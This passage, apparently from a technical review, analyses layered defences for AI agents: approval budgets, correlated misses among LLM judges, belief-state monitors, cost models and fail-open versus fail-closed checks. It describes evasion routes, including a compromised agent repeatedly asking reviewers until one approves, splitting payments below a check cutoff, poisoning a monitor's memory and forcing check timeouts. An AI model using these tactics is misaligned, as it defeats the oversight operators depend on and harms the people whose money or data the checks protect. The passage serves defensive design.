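A reviewer who is usually right may still approve a bad action if the agent can keep asking. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this with 13 tasks and 12 tools. They assumed that the reviewer catches a bad request with probability

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

where L is the average number of harmless requests per task and k counts earlier attempts and requests. The first factor is the reviewer's accuracy when fresh, the second represents tiredness from routine work, and the third represents the effect of repeated asking.

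They then simulated a fully compromised agent that tried every attack available to it. When human review was the only protection, a severe action, such as an unauthorized change to a system's configuration, went through in every run. Removing both kinds of fatigue reduced this only to 92.6 per cent of runs, because the chance of at least one miss grows with each request, as it does with an automatic auditor.

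An approval budget limits how many times the agent can ask for approval in one run. Once the agent reaches the limit, a program refuses every further request. The table shows the budget's effect when there was no other check.

| Requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
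| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

A budget of two approvals barely reduced the amount of work completed, because harmless tasks needed only 0.6 on average. But it let severe actions through in more than a third of runs.

Adding the strictest rule-based check, which ties permissions to the user's task, made a much larger difference. With it, no severe action went through at any budget. Human review still helped with false content in permitted actions. Sending actions to a reviewer after the agent had read untrusted data reduced the compromised agent's success rate from 23.1 to 8.7 per cent.

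These figures depend on a hypothetical reviewer who at first catches nine bad requests in ten. If real reviewers caught only 17 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, an attacker would usually need only one request.

ASU normally allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Kodathala and colleagues found that, against one of their simulated approvers, these limits cut the success rate of repeated requests from 100 per cent to between 45 and 60 per cent. None of the seven agent frameworks in which they could check for such limits had any within a run.

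An organization can also limit the load on each reviewer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each level of risk and tracking how long reviewers spend on each request. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Reviewers also need the authority to stop an agent and roll back staged actions. The organization can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding known bad requests to the queue and counting how many they catch, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

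## What several checkpoints catch together

A shop could screen a customer's email, have an auditor review the refund, and then ask an employee to approve it. An attack has to get past all three checks, while any one can stop a legitimate refund. Adding checks therefore tends to reduce missed attacks and increase false alarms. The size of each effect depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes.

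### The arithmetic

Suppose each of three checks misses 30 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent.

If the checks always miss the same attacks, the share is still 30 per cent, and the second and third checks add nothing.

For false alarms, suppose each of *n* independent checks wrongly objects with probability *f*. The chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is

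1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports a false positive rate of 2.3 per cent for its sanitizer and 15 messages between agents in a run of its six-agent system. If each message were checked independently at that rate, about 30 per cent of clean runs would raise at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). The figure would be lower if the alarms clustered in the same runs. Keeping it to 5 per cent with independent checks would require a false positive rate of 0.34 per cent per check, and a threshold that strict would probably miss more attacks.

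*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test with rates of this size, in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks on AgentDojo, but also 29.3 per cent of the runs without an attack.

A team can instead set a false-alarm limit for the whole run and adjust the threshold to meet it. *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate computers, does this with a limit of 10 per cent. The false-alarm rate tripled when its developers applied the same threshold to runs by a different planning model, so a team would need to reset the threshold whenever it changed models.

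### How often two checks miss the same action

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a check should block, such as commands that leak credentials. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed the same action 1.1 per cent of the time, but they did so 5.2 per cent of the time. The rules missed 13.4 per cent, more than either judge, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

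Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

*n* = ln(share missed by all) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the checks' individual miss rates. For the two Claude judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while the rules and a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Four judges together were worth only 1.65. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, as GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model were worth 1.26.

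These ranges count an action as missed if the judge referred it to a person. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they did not. The higher figure seems safer to plan with, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

A check's accuracy when tested alone poorly predicted how much it added to other checks. For each group of three judges, Yang counted how many of the actions the group missed would be caught by adding either the rules or the fourth judge. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 and the fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

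Checks miss some of the same cases partly because those cases are hard for every check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined defences against jailbreaks, including two detectors that read the same model's internal activity at different depths. The two detectors' failures had a correlation of 0.65, the highest of any pair, but only 0.03 above what the researchers expected if the detectors shared no weakness. Yang could not determine how much of the judges' overlap came from difficulty, and estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent.

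Checks that fail independently can still miss many cases. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of a set of cloud and infrastructure commands they were not written for. On commands collected by another team, every check missed most cases, and the misses of paired rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, then try to get it past the judge.

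### One detector at every stage

The overlap can be complete if a pipeline runs the same detector at every stage. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, analyse a detector without memory, which judges each item only by its content. Let *D*ₜ be 1 if the detector catches the attack at checkpoint *t*, and 0 if it doesn't. If the attack looks the same to the detector at all *K* checkpoints, then *D*₁ = *D*₂ = … = *D*ₖ, and

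P(at least one checkpoint catches it) = P(*D*₁ = 1).

The other checkpoints produce the same result. In the refund pipeline, a detector that did not flag "fraud team has approved £900" in the email would not flag it in the case note either.

This result depends on the attack looking the same at every checkpoint. A detector might miss the injected sentence but flag a payment to a new account, in which case checking both would help. *ChannelGuard*'s results partly fit the prediction, since its entrance gate provided most of the protection even though the same rule ran at five later points.

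Singh and colleagues also argue that a detector with memory can do better than one without. The best rule that uses memory can never be worse than the best rule without it, because it could ignore the memory. The rule with memory is better when the same item calls for different decisions depending on what came before. For example, a payment to a new account might be fine after a customer has closed a bank account, but not after an email with hidden text.

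In the simplest case, where a run is either under attack throughout or not at all, the ideal detector would update its belief at each step by

new odds of an attack = old odds × P(item | attack) / P(item | no attack).

Suppose one run in 100 is under attack, and a run contains three items that are each five times as likely to appear in an attack as in a normal run. One item raises the probability of an attack from 1 to about 5 per cent, and all three together raise it to 56 per cent. A detector that stops runs above 50 per cent would let all three items through if it judged each one separately, but would stop the run at the third if it considered them together.

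The calculation assumes that each item adds new evidence. If all three repeat the same sentence from the email, the second and third should barely change the odds. A detector that counted them separately would rate any claim the pipeline repeats as more suspicious than it should.

### Five checkpoints with a running record

Singh and colleagues built this idea into MMA-RAG-T, a defence for agents that look up documents and images before answering. A separate model, the trust agent, checks five things:

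1. the user's query
2. the tool call the agent has chosen
3. the documents it has retrieved
4. the outputs of its tools
5. the final response

At each checkpoint, the trust agent can approve the item, rewrite it to remove the suspicious part, or refuse and end the run. It also keeps a short written summary of its suspicions and earlier decisions, which the researchers call the belief state. The update is

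Φₜ = *f*(Φₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

where Φₜ₋₁ is the previous summary, *o*ₜ is the new item and *f* is one call to a language model. An exact probability calculation would be impossible with so many possible documents and attacks, so the model's judgement takes its place. Because the summary has a fixed format, the input at later checkpoints doesn't keep growing, as it would if the trust agent reread the full history. The five calls still more than tripled the average response time.

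The summary gives an attacker another target. The trust agent writes it after reading untrusted text, so an attacker might use a persuasive document to get a reassuring note into the summary, and later checkpoints would start from that note. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such repeated injection could work, but they did not test it.

A refund pipeline would also need its checks in a different order. In the published procedure, the trust agent reviews the tool call before the agent has the retrieved documents, so text planted in a document can affect only later steps. A shop would need another check between reading the email and sending the payment.

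### What memory added

Singh and colleagues tested different versions of the defence against instructions planted in retrieved documents, to separate the effect of memory from that of extra checkpoints. Without a defence, 76.5 per cent of these attacks succeeded.

| Where the trust agent checks | Attack success without memory | Attack success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Final response only | 56.7% (inferred) | 43.9% |
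| All five checkpoints | 56.7% | 30.3% |

The clearest result, in the second row, is that adding memory to the same five checkpoints reduced attack success by 26.4 percentage points. Refusals fell slightly, from 45 to 42, so most of the gain must have come from rewriting suspicious items or from refusing different ones.

The first row is less reliable because the researchers copied its memoryless figure, 56.7 per cent, from the row below instead of measuring it. They did this because their theory predicts that the two figures are equal, so the match between them cannot confirm the theory.

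The 43.9 per cent figure is also puzzling. In the published procedure, the summary starts empty for each query, so a trust agent that checks only the final response has no results from earlier checks to use, and memory should make no difference. Perhaps the test carried summaries over from earlier queries, or perhaps the true memoryless figure is closer to 44 per cent, which would mean that five memoryless checkpoints did worse than one.

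In the main results, the figure for the complete defence against the same type of attack is 15.7 per cent instead of 30.3. Both comparisons start from 76.5 per cent without a defence, and Singh and colleagues do not explain why the two results for the complete defence differ. The comparison of versions may have used a smaller or harder set of attacks.

| Type of attack | No defence | MMA-RAG-T |
|---|---|---|
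| Text planted in documents | 76.5% | 15.7% |
| Text in images, read by a text-recognition program | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Text in images, read directly by the model | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Harmful request by the user | 59.0% | 4.1% |
| Switching the agent to another tool | 82.1% | 63.5% |
| Gradual corruption over several turns | 48.5% | 8.9% |

The reported average reduction, a factor of 6.5, is the mean of six separate ratios, two of which exceed 11. But the average success rate across the six rows falls from about 50 to 17 per cent, a factor of three.

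The tests used models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o served as the trust agent and, for most attack types, also judged whether an attack had worked, so both might miss the same attacks. However, the judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in over 95 per cent of 750 cases. Results also varied with the protected model. With the defence in place, attacks through documents succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and 31.5 per cent against GPT-4o mini.

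The defence hardly changed the quality of answers to ordinary questions. That test does not show how often the defence wrongly blocks tool calls, which anyone running a pipeline that sends payments would need to know.

### When an attack looks like ordinary work

MMA-RAG-T did worst against attacks that switched the agent to a plausible but wrong tool, 63.5 per cent of which still succeeded. Singh and colleagues explain that such an attack can produce the same visible steps as legitimate work. Each step is then equally likely with or without an attack, so the ratio in the update formula is 1 and the estimated odds of an attack don't change, however many steps the system remembers.

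The researchers therefore recommend adding controls that don't depend on how suspicious the text looks, such as lists of permitted tools, checks on arguments and limits based on the user's query. A pipeline can also enforce rules on data flow or check a refund against the payment processor's records.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of defences on AgentDojo. An average of 1.7 per cent of attacks succeeded when one defence worked on text and the other restricted tools or checked actions, compared with 7.1 per cent when both worked on text. However, the first group contained stronger individual defences, and in both groups the pair was on average less than one percentage point better than its stronger member. The strength of the individual defences therefore explains much of the gap.

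The four defences in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* are also of different kinds, so its figures allow a rough test of whether the defences work independently. If the share of attacks each one lets through doesn't depend on the others, multiplying the four shares would predict the share that gets past all of them.

| Where the attack acted | Predicted if independent | Measured with all four |
|---|---|---|
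| User's input | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 1.3% | 3.4% |

In three categories, the combined defences stopped more attacks than predicted, which can happen when one defence catches what another tends to miss. In the fourth, more than twice as many attacks succeeded as predicted. Each category had only 150 to 200 attack texts, so a few cases could account for some of these differences.

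### Covering every stage

*S³* (Xiao, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested whether checks at different stages catch risks that other checks miss. A separate guard agent runs a different check at each of six points: the user's request, retrieved memory, the plan, the choice of tool, the tool's execution and its output. When the guard detects a risk, it tries to remove the cause so that the legitimate work can continue.

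The researchers used simulated household tasks that each combined a harmless action, such as moving a book, with a dangerous one, such as putting a credit card in a microwave. The danger entered at one of the six points. The table compares the complete system with AgentSpec, a set of rules that checks only the choice of tool. "Safe completion" means the agent finished the harmless part and the dangerous part did not happen.

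| Where the danger entered | Danger occurred, no guard | Danger occurred, AgentSpec only | Danger occurred, S³ | Safe completion, AgentSpec only | Safe completion, S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 100% | 2.2% | 0% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Memory | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Plan | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Choice of tool | 57.8% | 2.2% | 0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Execution | 95.6% | 97.8% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
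| Tool output | 54.8% | 1.5% | 0% | 79.3% | 100% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a check at one stage gives limited protection against risks from other stages. In their results, however, a late check prevented more harm than this suggests. AgentSpec, which checks the agent's choice of tool, stopped nearly everything that reached that stage, wherever it had entered. The earlier checks mostly helped the agent finish its work. An injection might already have made the agent abandon the user's task by the time AgentSpec blocked a dangerous call, and blocking the call did not make the agent resume it.

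The execution row represents a simulated accident, not an attack on the agent's decisions. The researchers changed the surroundings directly during the action, so no earlier check could have prevented it. S³ succeeded there by cleaning up afterwards, for example by switching off an appliance and removing spilled water. This kind of cleanup would not work for an irreversible payment.

Without its recovery step, S³ still detected every danger, but safe completion fell to between 0 and 15 per cent.

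The perfect scores are partly due to the test, because Xiao and colleagues tailored the rules in AgentSpec and in the execution check to the benchmark's dangers. They warn that the rules may do worse on unfamiliar dangers. In separate tests, none of the six checks blocked a harmless example, but rules written for more varied work would probably raise false alarms. Unlike the checks in MMA-RAG-T, these don't pass information about suspected attacks to one another, which the researchers suggest as future work.

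### Checks that get in each other's way

Extra checks can also break a pipeline by changing what later checks receive. Chen and colleagues ran 66 arrangements of 13 defences, including each defence alone and an agent with none. These are two of the combinations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Defences | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Marking the boundaries of outside text, limiting the tools | 77.5% | 0.4% |
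| Marking outside text, two cleaners, an action check | 5.0% | 0% |

The last combination stopped every attack largely because the agent could hardly do anything. The researchers traced 30 of its 38 failures on ordinary tasks to interactions between the defences and only six to a single defence.

In one case, a user asked the agent to copy the title "Help me" into a file. One defence added markers to show that the title came from outside. This made the text long enough to be checked by a cleaner that normally skips very short text. The cleaner treated the marked title as a possible command and deleted "Help", so the agent wrote only "me". Running the cleaner before adding the markers solved the problem. In other failures, a defence altered a file number that a tool needed or removed evidence that an action check relied on.

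Keeping a record of where the cleaned text came from raised the four-part combination's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 5 to 35 per cent, and still no attacks succeeded. The rate also depended on the model. Even without that record, the combination completed about half the tasks with Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *AgentDyn* showed that limiting the tools at the start works badly when a task changes course, so the two-part combination may look better here than it would elsewhere.

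When Chen and colleagues wrote attacks for each complete combination, 8 per cent succeeded in each case. The four-part combination prevented the agent from doing most of its ordinary work, but was no harder for an informed attacker to beat than the other.

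## Latency, cost and the choice of what to check

A check that compares two order numbers finishes almost immediately, while one that uses a model to reread the whole run can take longer than the work it protects. False blocks also cost money, because someone has to resolve them. Whether a check is worth running depends on how much delay it adds, how much its false blocks cost, how likely an attack is and how much an attacker could take.

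### Measured overheads

The table shows what several checks added. A dash means that the researchers did not report the figure.

| Check | Measured per | Time without it | Time added | Model calls added | Tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message signing and sanitizing | Run of six agents, 15 messages | 4.8 s | 0.225 s | – | – |
| SafeFlow | Harmful workflow | – | 8.8 s | 3.7 | – |
| MMA-RAG-T, five checkpoints | Ordinary question | 2.59 s | 6.05 s | Up to 5 | 4,300–6,200 (estimate) |
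| PAA | Pending action | – | – | 3–4 | 64,000–71,000 |
| ARGUS | Pending tool call, Codex runs | – | – | 14–32 | 136,000–272,000 |
| VIGIL | Pending tool call, Codex runs | – | – | 31 | 290,000–302,000 |

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, signing a message took 3 milliseconds and sanitizing it took 12. Over 15 messages, the two steps add up to 225 milliseconds, or 4.7 per cent of the run. Limits on each agent's tools added no time, because the researchers set them before the run.

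Dai and colleagues timed SafeFlow on 440 harmful workflows. It took 9.5 seconds on the workflows it blocked and 4.3 seconds on those it released. Ordinary workflows might take closer to 4.3 seconds, but the researchers did not time them.

MMA-RAG-T raised the response time to 8.64 seconds because its checkpoints run one after another, each using the previous one's summary. If all five ran on every question, each added about 1.2 seconds.

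The last three rows come from Liu and colleagues, who counted requests and tokens but not seconds or dollars. The ranges cover medians for different models and sets of runs. The record an auditor must read before judging an action has a median length of 20,000 to 22,000 tokens, so reading it three times accounts for most of PAA's total. Their runs contain about three pending actions each, which puts PAA at roughly 220,000 tokens per run. ARGUS was less predictable, and one in ten tool calls needed at least 93 requests. The test may overstate how many requests and tokens VIGIL needs, because it repeated VIGIL's preparation for every action, and a live system might do that once per run.

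These figures can't be used to rank the checks because they describe different units of work (a run, a question or a single action), and SafeFlow's figures come only from attacks. The models and the amount of text they read also differ. Token counts don't translate directly into prices, because providers may charge less for text they have recently processed. Liu and colleagues warn that their counts support comparisons only between auditors that use the same model.

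### A fast classifier backed by a slow one

One way to save money is to reserve careful reasoning for suspicious actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews tool calls in two stages. The fast stage outputs a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. The slow stage runs only on actions the fast stage flags, and reasons through each before deciding.

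If the fast stage costs c₁, the slow stage costs c₂ and the fast stage flags a share *s* of actions, the average cost per action is

c₁ + *s* × c₂.

The fast stage flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. If the slow stage cost ten times as much as the fast one, running the fast stage on every action and the slow stage only on flagged ones would cost less than a fifth as much as running the slow stage on everything. The two stages receive almost the same input, so the slow stage can reuse most of the fast stage's processing.

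| Actions tested | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slow stage can release an action but cannot catch one that the fast stage has allowed, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses. The 17 per cent represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

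None of the three sets was designed to test injections. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out tool results and the agent's own messages shortens the input and keeps planted text away from the classifier, but the input then doesn't show where a value came from. For the false refund of $3,612.59, the input would include the request to reconcile refunds and the payment call, but not the planted note or the payment record that contradicted the note.

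When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

Codex has a similar limit. It stops the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

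Such limits work only if false blocks are rare. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would accumulate 20 blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, but at 6 per cent it would do so after only about 330. Even at the lower rate, a task with 200 checked actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent. If the agent can try another route, such a block usually leads to a retry rather than ending the task.

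Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says only that the mode's effect on token use, cost and delay may be small. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging users on several subscription plans for the tokens the classifier uses for its checks. Someone building a separate pipeline would still pay for each check.

### How many blocks are real attacks

Suppose one pending action in 1,000 is attack-driven, and a check has 86 per cent recall and a 6 per cent false-block rate, close to PAA's results with Claude Sonnet 5. Out of 100,000 actions, the check would block 86 of the 100 attack-driven ones and 5,994 of the 99,900 others. Only 1.4 per cent of its 6,080 blocks would stop real attacks.

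In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are attack-driven, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are real attacks is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A check that caught every attack would raise the share of blocks that are real attacks only from 1.4 to 1.6 per cent. Lowering the false-block rate to 0.4 per cent, with recall unchanged, would raise it to 18 per cent. For half the blocks to be real attacks, the false-block rate would have to fall below one in 1,000.

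A reviewer who found one attack among 70 blocked payments might soon stop looking closely. But the check could still be worthwhile, because a false block usually costs far less than a successful theft.

### When a check pays for itself

The calculation needs three more quantities:

- *L* is the loss if an attack-driven action goes through.
- *c* is the cost of running the check once.
- *B* is the cost of one false block, including the time someone spends clearing it.

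For an average action, the check prevents a loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It costs *c* every time it runs. It also wrongly blocks a share *f* of the actions that are not attack-driven, which adds (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*. The check therefore pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*.

If attacks are rare, 1 − *p* is almost 1, and the condition becomes

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *f* × *B*.

For the false refund, *L* is $3,612.59. With recall of 0.86, a false-block rate of 0.06, and assumed costs of 5 cents per check and $2 per false block, the check pays if

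*p* > (0.05 + 0.06 × 2) / (0.86 × 3,612.59) = 0.17 / 3,106.83,

or about 1 in 18,000. The next table shows how this threshold moves when one assumption changes.

| Change | Check pays if attacks are more common than |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 18,000 |
| The check costs nothing to run | 1 in 26,000 |
| The false-block rate falls to 0.4% | 1 in 54,000 |
| A false block costs $10 | 1 in 4,800 |
| The payment is $40 | 1 in 200 |
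| The shop can undo the action for $1 | 1 in 6 |

(The last row uses the full formula, because *p* is no longer small.)

False blocks account for 12 of the 17 cents that the check costs per action, so reducing them helps more than making the check free. Reversible actions seldom justify an expensive check, as the last row shows. If the shop can restore a file for a dollar, it can lose at most a dollar, provided it notices the damage in time.

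The assumed cost of 5 cents per check is low for PAA. At about 67,000 tokens per action, 5 cents implies a price of 75 cents per million tokens. At $3 per million, the check would cost 20 cents and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 9,700.

If a person can override the check, its recall *r* should count only the attacks that remain blocked after that person's decision. This matters because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. If the pipeline already has other checks, *r* should be the share of the attacks those checks miss that the new check would catch. If two models tend to miss the same actions, that share could be much lower than the recall measured for either one alone.

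### Estimating how often attacks get through

The least certain quantity is *p*, because it depends on both how often attackers try and how often the agent obeys them. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each. Without Claude Code's classifier, an average of 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, compared with 19.03 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex without an automatic reviewer.

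Suppose one refund case in 1,000 contains planted instructions, and each successful attack produces one bad payment. *p* would then be about 1 in 1.1 million at an attack success rate of 0.09 per cent, and about 1 in 5,300 at 19.03 per cent. The check in the refund example would be worth its cost only at the higher of these two rates.

The lower figure doesn't justify dropping a shop's payment check. The attacks in that test had been optimized against an older Claude model, and the scenarios didn't involve refunds. Liu and colleagues found many working attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 by tailoring the planted text to each task. Attackers would also have more reason to try if they learned that a shop had no check, so past incidents are weak evidence of what *p* would be after the check was removed.

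### Checking everything, or only some actions

Products differ in how much they check. An organization can connect an outside security service to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Microsoft describes a preview version in which the agent sends details of every proposed tool call to that service, which allows or blocks the call. Claude Code skips the classifier for reading, searching and editing files inside the project, because those actions either change nothing or leave a version the user can restore.

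Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach. Its reviewer examines only requests to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

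The reviewer caught 99.3 per cent of synthetic injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload files. The rate fell to 90.2 per cent when attempts to delete or tamper with data were included, although Trębacz and colleagues judged most of the additional misses too minor to block. Neither figure covers harm done entirely within the sandbox, which the reviewer never examines, so the savings depend on where the boundary is drawn. OpenAI recommends adjusting the boundary if too many routine actions need review, for example by allowing one specific test command instead of every command that starts with "python".

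The refund pipeline has four handoffs, and at least two of its actions, the payment and the reply to the customer, are irreversible. The table compares three placements for an ordinary case, using the costs assumed earlier and treating false blocks as independent.

| What the shop checks | Checks per case | Average cost per case | Chance of a false block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every handoff and both actions | 6 | $1.02 | 31% |
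| Both irreversible actions | 2 | $0.34 | 12% |
| A random tenth of irreversible actions | 0.2 | $0.03 | 1% |

Checking every handoff with a model is wasteful because most handoffs are harmless, and each check can raise a false alarm. Checks on the form of a message don't need a model, so they cost far less and could run at every handoff.

Checking a random sample of payments costs less than checking them all, but it lets most attacks through. If the shop checks a tenth of payments with 86 per cent recall, it stops only 8.6 per cent of those caused by attacks. Sampling also can't make an uneconomic check worthwhile, because it reduces the benefit and the cost in the same proportion. If checking one payment is worth the cost, so is checking every similar payment, unless there aren't enough reviewers.

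Choosing by value makes more sense. Rearranging the earlier condition, the shop should check any payment for which

*L* > (*c* + *f* × *B*) / (*p* × *r*).

The cutoff is about $2,000 if attacks cause one payment in 10,000, and about $200 if they cause one in 1,000. An attacker who knew the cutoff could split a large refund into smaller ones, so the program should apply the cutoff to the total paid to each customer or account over some period.

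A random sample can still show what the system misses, but it has to be large. If one payment in 10,000 results from an attack, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing one.

### Running the check alongside other work

A pipeline can avoid some of the delay by doing reversible work while a check runs. SafeFlow lets low-risk and reversible steps proceed while it holds irreversible ones. In the refund pipeline, the fourth stage could put the payment in a queue, and the fifth could draft the customer's letter while an auditor reviewed the payment. The pipeline would hold both the payment and the letter until the auditor had finished.

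The wait that remains is

max(0, time for the check − time for the other work).

If the check takes 8.8 seconds and runs at the same time as 6 seconds of drafting, the customer waits an extra 2.8 seconds instead of 8.8. The model calls cost the same, and the shop wastes the drafting work if the auditor blocks the payment. Overlapping helps only if the other work doesn't need the payment's result.

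Checks are harder to run in parallel when they share a memory. Singh and colleagues suggest that MMA-RAG-T could check retrieved documents and tool outputs at the same time, skip some checkpoints for low-risk questions, or use smaller models for easier checks, but they tested none of these changes. Two checks that started together could not use each other's findings, so the system would lose some of the benefit of its running summary unless it combined the results before the next step.

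The detector of unusual messages in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* runs asynchronously, so the agents do not wait for it. This works for alerts about reversible edits, but an asynchronous monitor can stop a payment only if the payment waits for the monitor's result.

### Checking only the last action

The cheapest way to protect the money in the refund pipeline is a single check on the payment. This check works much better with a record of what happened earlier. When Dai and colleagues limited SafeFlow's evidence to each step's immediate surroundings, it reconstructed the harmful path in 63.5 per cent of attacks, and 25.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. With evidence from all the earlier steps, it reconstructed the path in 89.2 per cent of attacks, and the success rate fell to 12.4 per cent. A pipeline that checks only at the end therefore needs to record its handoffs, even if no model reviews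 them at the time.

Checking only the final action of a run misses some attacks. If a customer's email plants a false rule in the memory of a shop's AI agent, that day's payment may be unaffected. The shop would have to check the memory entry when the agent saves it, or check every later payment that relies on it. Fetching a web address can also leak private data long before the final step.

A late check may also lack information when one agent delegates work to another. When Claude Code's main agent assigns work to a second agent, a classifier watching only the second agent would treat the assignment as the user's request. Anthropic runs the classifier at delegation, when it can still compare the assignment with what the user asked for. It runs the classifier again on the second agent's full list of actions when the results come back. This second check only adds a warning, so the main agent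 can still use the results.

Blocking an injected instruction late in a refund pipeline can leave the customer without a refund. By the time an auditor stops a payment to a thief, the earlier stages may have dropped the customer's genuine request, and the operator has already paid for those stages' model calls.

Checking only the final response might cut the delay MMA-RAG-T adds from 6 seconds to about 1.2, but the tests by Singh and colleagues suggest that more attacks would succeed.

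### When the check itself fails

When a check crashes, returns an unusable answer or runs out of time, some products let the action through (fail open) and others block it (fail closed).

Copilot Studio gives an outside security service one second to respond, and Microsoft states that the agent assumes approval if no answer arrives in time. This fail-open behavior appears to be optional, because Pangea, whose security product can perform the check, documents a configurable response to timeouts. SafeFlow took more than four seconds even on the workflows it released, and a check that slow would almost never stop an action if the agent failed open after one second.

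Vaughan (2026) reports in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* that Codex fails closed, denying a request if the reviewer times out, returns malformed output or can't be reached because of a service error. OpenAI separates timeouts from real denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Anthropic says that Claude Code sessions that can't use its classifier start with manual approval instead.

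The choice can also be put in terms of expected loss. Let *q* be the probability that an action is attack-driven, given that its check has failed. Letting the action through costs *q* × *L* on average, and stopping it costs about *B*. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

*q* > *B* / *L*.

For the $3,612.59 refund and a false block that costs $2, the threshold is about 1 in 1,800. Attacks may be rarer than that during an ordinary outage, so failing open could look cheaper. But if attackers can make the check fail, for example by submitting a document so long that the check times out, *q* could be far higher than the usual attack rate.

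Staging also makes failing closed less disruptive, because a queued refund can wait until the checking service recovers. For a payment, the program can retry the check once or twice and then hold the call for a person to review. For a draft edit that the shop can undo, the program can let the edit through and record that it wasn't checked.
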